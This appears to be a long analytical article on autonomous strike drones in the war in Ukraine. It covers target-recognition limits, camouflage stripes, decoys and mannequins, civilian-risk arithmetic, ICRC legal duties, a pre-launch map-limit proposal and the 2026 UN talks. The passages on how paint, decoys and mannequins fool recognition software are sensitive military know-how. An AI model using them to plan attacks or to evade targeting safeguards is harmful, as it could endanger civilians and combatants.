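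A sharper picture would help only with differences that a camera can see, perhaps including the coloured tape that soldiers wear to mark their side. It wouldn't show whether a man in a work jacket is repairing a road or laying a mine. Both armies also drive Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, which is one reason Sumlenny worries about friendly equipment.

Limits on the kind of target are harder to apply when soldiers use civilian vehicles. A van full of ammunition is a lawful target but can look identical to a van full of bread, which isn't. Russian mobile fire groups, which protect roads against drones, ride in pickup trucks with machine guns. A program that may attack any pickup puts farmers who drive them at risk, while one limited to pickups with guns has to detect the gun. On the 1,280-pixel camera from the earlier lock-range example, a machine gun 1.5 metres long covers only about two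 pixels at 500 metres.

The pilot has the same picture as the software but has more ways to resolve his doubts. He can watch the van for a few minutes, see who gets out or ask the crew of a reconnaissance drone. Army drivers who know that the software looks for green army trucks have a good reason to carry supplies in white ones, and each white truck they use makes real civilian trucks more suspect.

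Wounded and surrendering soldiers pose a different problem, because the law protects them based on their condition or actions. It forbids attacking a soldier who clearly surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight, unless he resumes fighting or tries to escape. But a network that labels him "soldier" will probably still do so after he drops his rifle. To detect a surrender, it would have to track gestures over several seconds, often from above and in poor light.

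Even a person finds it hard to tell whether a motionless soldier is dead, wounded or pretending. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, said in 2024 that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see an FPV drone above them, according to UNIAN's summary of an article in The Telegraph. Software that ignored every motionless body would spare the wounded, but it would also spare soldiers who were playing dead, which commanders might not accept. Someone who wants to surrender may find no enemy soldier to surrender to. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up.

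### Stripes, inflatable tanks and retraining

In the weeks before June 2026, zebra stripes began to appear on Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a neural network learns to link colours, patterns and textures to labels, so stripes missing from its training pictures would make it less reliable. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected the effect to be brief. Engineers would have to retrain the network on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the paint. RFE/RL had already seen a truck with black-and-white swirls.

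UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness brittleness. The stripes are unlikely to fool a person, and most strike drones still had human operators in July, according to the Ukrainian news site Коментарі's summary of an Economist article. The paint suggests that Russian units worry about recognition software. It doesn't show that the software was choosing targets, since confusing the software would also make it less useful to a pilot.

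Ukraine's army wants the software to recognise the trucks it now misses, but fixing this could put civilians at risk. De Cubber said that a network trained on military buses shouldn't apply the same label to school buses. If engineers retrain the software to accept trucks in any colour and pattern, they remove some of the features that distinguish an army truck from a grocer's truck.

Testing has to cover both missed targets and false alarms. CSIS describes a set of test pictures that Ukraine's defence ministry keeps apart from its training data. For a network that looks for a certain tank, the set includes pictures of tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, which show how often the network misses a disguised tank. To measure false alarms on civilians, the set would also need many pictures of tractors, buses and ambulances, and CSIS doesn't mention any.

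Decoys exploit false alarms. Russian units use inflatable tanks with heaters that imitate a running engine on a thermal camera, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Война муляжей* (2025). The Ukrainian decoy maker Oleh Kostiukov told the newspaper Fakty that his metal-framed models also show up in infrared. In Focus's *Навіть тепловий слід лишають* (2024), he prices a model at $3,000 and the Lancet drone it attracts at $20,000 to $30,000. He says inflatables fool a drone only from far away, but he sells the metal-framed models that compete with them.

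If he is right, distance could explain an apparent contradiction in CSIS's report, which says in one place that AI can identify decoys and in another that decoys confuse it. A drone might lock onto a rubber tank at a kilometre, then get a clear enough image at 50 metres to identify it as a decoy. That would help only if the software classified the target again during the approach and could break off the attack. Software that only tracked a patch of the image would keep steering the drone into the decoy.

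Decoys can waste a large share of attacks even when the software recognises every shape correctly. Focus's *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025) relays a BBC report that, for some types of weapon, more than half of those deployed in Ukraine are fakes.

### Five percent and thirty percent

The risk to civilians under a class limit depends on where the drones are used. Suppose drones attack 100 vehicles without a pilot's approval in an area where 5 percent of the vehicles are civilian, and the software can't tell them from military ones. If a drone is equally likely to find any vehicle, about 5 of the attacks will hit civilian vehicles. If 30 percent of the vehicles are civilian, about 30 will. A group of ten drones would have a 40 percent chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle in the first area and 97 percent in the second.

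Better software lowers these numbers, and camouflage can raise them. Let *c* be the civilian share of vehicles, *a* the fraction of civilian vehicles that the software accepts as targets, and *m* the fraction of military vehicles that it accepts. If each drone searches until it finds something it accepts, the civilian share of attacks is *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*m*). The table uses assumed values for all three.

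| What the software does | Civilian vehicles in 100 attacks, if 5% of traffic is civilian | If 30% is civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every vehicle | 5 | 30 |
| Rejects 80% of civilian vehicles and, by mistake, 10% of military ones | 1 | 9 |
| Accepts every civilian vehicle but misses half the military ones because of their paint | 10 | 46 |

The software in the second row is far better than the undiscriminating software in the first, but it attacks more civilian vehicles on the busier road (9) than the first does on the quieter road (5). A commander could therefore reduce the danger more by choosing a quieter road than by buying better software. In the third row, camouflage stripes hide army trucks from the software, so civilian vehicles make up a larger share of those it can still find.

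The real shares are unknown. RFE/RL reports that some of the roads under attack carry both kinds of traffic. The R-280 highway to Crimea passes through Mariupol, Berdiansk and Melitopol, but nobody has published a count of the vehicles on it or tested any of these systems on a similar mix. If a pilot looks at each vehicle first, the result also depends on his error rate, which is unpublished.

### From vehicles to people

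Software has been able to recognise people since at least April 2024, when Wild Hornets showed a program that outlined them. A year later, CSIS listed infantry among the classes that ZIR recognises. It is much harder to establish whether either army now permits software to choose people as targets.

In May 2026 the Russian Telegram channel Dva Mayora said that Ukrainian drones showed signs of homing in on "facial contours" and a matching heat signature stored on board. Chase Tactical's *Ukraine Deploys AI Drones with Facial Recognition and Heat Signature Targeting* states that Ukraine hasn't confirmed this and that the site couldn't verify it. The claim spread with videos that supposedly showed a drone hitting a Russian soldier at head height. A Ukrainian open-source channel thought the drone had simply fired a directional charge from about 10 metres away.

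That explanation is more convincing. With the same 1,280-pixel camera, a face 20 centimetres tall would be about one pixel tall at 100 metres and 13 at 10 metres, so the drone would have to be very close to the soldier before it could follow a face. It could home in on body heat from further away, but that doesn't require facial recognition. The headline also goes beyond the claim. Software that detects a face can't necessarily identify the person, and the channel didn't say that the drones were looking for particular people.

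In November 2026, reports described Russian mannequins in uniform beside roads in occupied Ukraine, some on pickups with dummy machine guns. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* traces the reports to a twelve-second video from the Ukrainian channel Exilenova+, which suspected the figures were meant to fool drones that recognise targets by themselves. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes that there is no reliable evidence on whether they work.

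The mannequins are weak evidence that software is choosing people as targets. Russian troops were already putting them out in October 2024, when UNIAN described them as decoys meant to fool piloted FPV drones. The newer ones imitate the mobile fire groups, which Ukrainian military intelligence drone operators had been attacking since May, according to Focus. If people were picking those targets, Russian troops would still have a reason to set up mannequins that could fool an operator at a distance.

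CIA director John Ratcliffe has named Ukraine's AI strike drones as one of the main causes of Russian recruits' deaths, TSN reports, citing Bloomberg. If he is right, drones with some form of AI kill many people. But a pilot can lock a drone onto a soldier as easily as onto a truck, and TSN's account of Ratcliffe's remark leaves unclear whether pilots or software select the people killed.

There is good evidence that Ukraine's guided drones attack people whom pilots have chosen, but little that its forces routinely let software choose human targets. The ban reportedly forbids this, and Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed test near Bakhmut is the only detailed claim that it has happened. The rules are more likely to loosen first for vehicles, since some versions of the ban may not cover them, though an attack on a truck usually kills its driver too.

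Russia may already have gone further. If Beskrestnov's account of the market at Velykyi Burluk is right, V2Us selected a place where civilians had gathered. But he describes both parked vehicles and a crowd, so it would still be unclear whether the V2Us were permitted to target people or the people were just near a permitted target.

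## The case for and against limits set before launch

If a crew can't recall a drone, any limits on what it attacks must be in place before the link fails. Lawyers, soldiers and campaigners disagree about whether such limits can replace a person who looks at the target, and how strict they would have to be.

### Whom the law binds

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the three main duties that international humanitarian law, the law of war, imposes on anyone who attacks. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means holding back when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, such as checking the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

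An ammunition truck alone on a dirt track is a lawful target. If it stops beside a full bus, it is still a military objective, but attacking it might kill so many passengers that the attack would be disproportionate. Software that only recognises trucks, however accurately, would treat both situations the same.

All three duties fall on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules and helps victims of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through human decisions. Some of its rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander, unlike a drone, can be guilty of breaking them.

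What the commander must know depends on whether a person or the drone picks the target. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. That includes a drone that searches a bounded area for its own target, but not one that locks onto a target a person has already picked. The ICRC argues that an attack by a searching drone begins when the crew activates the search, because that is the last time a human can judge it. The commander must then be satisfied that every strike the drone could make would be lawful, anywhere in its search area and for as long as it is active. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles there to trigger a strike, the attack is indiscriminate.

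This is the ICRC's reading, though the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if the attack were taken to begin any later, nobody could make the judgement, because the drone would already be out of reach.

Precaution may also affect which drone a crew should use. If a fibre-optic drone is available, the commander arguably needs a reason, such as a shortage of cable, to send a drone that nobody can recall.

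### Carey's map

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a system of limits set in advance. He argues that human approval of each attack can no longer be the main safeguard because it requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link, and where links survive, operators face more targets than they can properly review. Carey says an operator who approves the software's suggestions within seconds only formally approves the machine's choice, without exercising judgement. He accepts that fibre-optic drones and quieter areas still allow real approval.

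He would have commanders make two decisions earlier. One is which program the drone runs, which sets the target classes it may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose among preset programs for different threats instead of approving every interception. But a warship is slow and mostly defends itself, whereas an attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight. A program cautious enough for the village would waste the drone over the field, and the commander can't change it after the link fails.

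Before launch, the commander divides a map of the ground into cells, rates the risk in each and limits how much autonomy drones can have there for a set period. Each drone has a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out each program. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone certified to attack tanks could choose its own tank during that period. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could choose a target, and any other would need direct human control. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it changes mode by itself when it crosses into a cell with a different limit. When the period ends, it switches to its most restrictive mode and stays there until someone loads a new map.

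Each cell of the map would have an author, a rating and an expiry time, so investigators could ask who classified it and whether they were right. Small Wars Journal notes that it is otherwise unclear whether to hold the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state responsible. A readable map in a wreck would also show what the commander had permitted, which examiners of captured drones usually can't establish. An army might well encrypt the map for that reason, so investigators would probably depend on the copy at headquarters.

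### When the drone doesn't know where it is

Carey's plan works only if the drone knows which cell it is in. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors build up. Carey replies that engineers can measure this drift and refuse to certify a drone for cells too small to allow for it.

Suppose the error in a drone's estimated position is 2 percent of the distance flown, or 200 metres after 10 kilometres. The drone is then certain to be inside a square cell 500 metres on each side only if its estimated position is at least 200 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 100 metres on each side in the middle, or 4 percent of the cell. If the estimated position is anywhere else in the cell, the drone might be over a neighbouring cell, which could contain a hospital.

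| Distance flown | Position error at 2% | Usable share of a 500 m cell | Usable share of a 2 km cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 m | 36% | 81% |
| 10 km | 200 m | 4% | 64% |
| 30 km | 600 m | None | 16% |
| 100 km | 2 km | None | None |

The error also grows while the drone searches. A drone that flies 10 kilometres to its cell and then circles for 20 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour has flown 30 kilometres, and by then its error is too large for it to use the smaller cell. It can correct the error by matching the ground to stored pictures, but only while its camera has a clear view.

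Carey doesn't specify what the most restrictive mode would be for a drone without a link. Such a drone can't ask a person for approval, so the mode would have to be not attacking, which leaves a live warhead to deal with, as a timeout does. Read strictly, his rule would also make a drone break off its dive if the window closed two seconds before impact.

### What the Red Cross would require

The ICRC has recommended limits on area and time since 2021, but its limits are much stricter than Carey's in other ways.

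| | Carey | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Any class the drone has a certificate for | Only objects that are military by nature |
| People as targets | Not excluded | Banned |
| Area and time | Map cells with an expiry | Limits on area, duration and scale |
| Where civilians are present | A lower ceiling of autonomy | No use |
| Supervision after launch | Not required in low-risk cells | Required, with the means to intervene |

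A tank is military by nature, wherever it is. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but stops being one once they get off and it returns to civilian use. Under the ICRC's rule, software could choose among armoured vehicles on a supply road but not among pickups and lorries. The rule would also bar any drone that picks its own target, however accurate, from striking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

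The ICRC wants to ban autonomous attacks on people largely because software can't reliably recognise who is wounded or surrendering. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. An army that used many autonomous drones at once might also keep hitting the wounded until nobody was left alive, which could violate the rule against fighting so that there are no survivors.

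ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language that bans any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The wording resembles that of the ban on anti-personnel mines. The proposed ban wouldn't prevent a pilot from locking onto a soldier, but it would clearly cover drones sent to attack everyone they recognise, as Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut.

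Required supervision is the hardest of these limits to combine with a drone built to work through jamming. But the ICRC's list mentions self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary", which may allow a drone with a timer instead of a supervisor.

### A moral line, better pilots and the cost in lives

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York and vice chair of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

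One version of the moral case does not depend on how often the software is wrong. It holds that whoever kills a person should at least have decided to attack that person, and an operator who only chooses a map cell has not decided this about anyone. On this view, a smaller cell or a shorter time window would make such killings rarer but no less wrong, and better target recognition wouldn't change that.

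The usual reply to Asaro is that armies already kill people whom nobody has picked out, for example with artillery fired at an area. He could answer that this is a reason to restrict artillery, not to add another weapon. His argument is harder to defend for objects than for people. If software picks an unmanned radar in an empty field, it is hard to say who has been wronged. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people would meet most of the moral objection without applying to the radar.

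Some soldiers have a more practical objection, that people still do the job better. The captain who brings new technology into the Khartiia brigade compared progress towards autonomous weapons to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building, and said "we are inside the building but only on the first floor". He thought weapons that can identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target by themselves would need "a waterfall of money". If he is right, armies would gain more from cable, relays and satellite links than from Carey's map. The 81 percent hit rate of K-2's satellite-linked drones supports this view. But he was speaking in 2025, and software has improved since. Where no link reaches the target, even a skilled pilot can't steer the drone, so the alternative to software is a preset target or no attack.

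Makers and officials argue that people die when these drones are delayed. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Nazar Bihun, who writes software for locked attacks at NORDA, has doubts about his work. "I think we created the monster," he said. But he often visits the Field of Mars, a Lviv cemetery that ran out of space in December 2025 with almost 1,300 graves, and finds his reason to continue there. If a rule stops a drone from hitting an ammunition truck and soldiers die as a result, their deaths matter too, and a country under invasion has good reason to give them a lot of weight.

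This argument is strong for target lock, where a person has already chosen the target. It is weaker for letting software choose the target, because nobody has published how many attacks crews gave up for lack of approval. Smith also points out that most civilians killed by mistake are Ukrainian. Restrictions therefore save some Ukrainian lives but lead to the loss of others, and no published data show which effect is larger.

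### Is the front line empty of civilians?

The case for letting software choose targets is strongest where there are no civilians. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, who describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front line where movement is close to suicidal. By other estimates the belt is 15 to 20 kilometres deep and growing. Smith explains that the more safely a commander can assume that anyone moving there is hostile, the easier it is to justify attacks on targets chosen by software.

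But some civilians may remain even where conditions are deadly. They probably spend most of their time under cover, which makes them hard for a reconnaissance drone to count. If one of them goes out for water, the assumption that anyone moving is hostile would get him killed.

Even if every civilian has left a front-line zone, there is still a risk of attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are likely to be most common where the fighting is worst. The absence of civilians is therefore a good argument for letting software attack tanks but a poor one for letting it attack people.

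Many Hornet strikes on roads fall far outside the belt, and some of the roads carry civilian traffic. Carey would presumably set a low limit on autonomy in the cells containing these roads. On many of the roads, that would rule out the "hunting mode" the Azov officer described.

### How fast a map goes stale

A commander's correct classification of a cell may be out of date ten minutes later because people move. Suppose a crew checks a 500-metre cell and finds nobody there. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 450 metres in five minutes and 2.7 kilometres in 30. To be sure that nobody can walk into the cell within five minutes, the crew must know that an area of about 1.8 square kilometres, including the cell, is empty. For a 30-minute window, that area grows to about 29 square kilometres, more than 100 times the area of the cell.

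Shortening the window therefore helps much more than shrinking the cell. With a 30-minute window, halving the cell's sides to 250 metres only reduces the area to check from 29 to 26 square kilometres. If a road runs through the cell, even a five-minute window may be too long unless someone is watching the road, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 kilometres in that time.

Short windows don't suit distant targets. A drone that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour needs an hour to reach a road 100 kilometres away, so the commander's information from launch is an hour old when the search begins. He can send an update only if the link still works. A drone flown to the area over a satellite link could receive its map just before the search. That would solve much of the problem, but only where jamming isn't the reason for using autonomy.

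Carey admits that getting the map right and keeping it right is "the real work". He expects AI to get better than people at classifying cells in real time and would welcome maps drafted by software, provided a human still approves them. That could recreate the problem he started with, because a commander who approves hundreds of drafted cells an hour is also signing without proper review. Carey answers that armies can make the cells large enough for a person to review each one properly. Larger cells also tolerate more drift, but they contain more people and more variety, so a single rating for the whole cell is less accurate.

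### Does approving an area approve a target?

Smith notes that in a bounded search like the one reported near Bakhmut, the human approves an area rather than a particular person or vehicle. Carey considers approving an area a real legal judgement, since distinction and proportionality depend heavily on where civilians are. As precedents, he notes that commanders already set no-fire areas, declare minefields, and open and close kill boxes, which are grid squares where forces may attack for a set time.

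Kill boxes are a weaker precedent than they seem, because aircrews attacking inside one still identify their own targets. Kill boxes show that armies can manage boundaries that expire, but not that a boundary can replace a person identifying the target. Mines are a closer but discouraging precedent. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and many states banned anti-personnel mines after seeing what they did to civilians. Carey's expiry times would avoid one of the worst features of mines, that they stay dangerous for years.

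Whether approving an area counts as judging a target probably depends on what the drone might find there. If the software would accept only lawful targets in that area, approving the area amounts to approving each target. Approving "tanks in this field for the next five minutes" could meet that standard if the crew has checked the field. Approving "vehicles on this road this afternoon" could not, because the commander can't judge vehicles without knowing which ones will come. The ICRC's requirement to consider every possible strike leads to the same result.

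National rules are less precise. Ukraine's reported ban would probably forbid both orders. The US defence department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Smith thinks that phrase is broad enough to cover planners' judgement when they design the mission. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends that the US government specify when commanders may take people out of the decision, especially under jamming.

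### The UN talks in late 2026

No treaty specifically requires any of these limits. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) would have asked states to control the effects of autonomous weapons by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. By August 2026 negotiators had removed the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC complained that the text also lacked a ban on targeting people. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to an unofficial transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh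 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that a few delegations had pushed through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, a state could decide that programming a Molniya to fly to a petrol station is sufficient human control.

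The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

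Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 without promising that it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

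Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where a single country couldn't block a treaty. There may be enough support, since 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October. But Russia could refuse to join, and Ukraine might then hesitate to accept limits its opponent had rejected.
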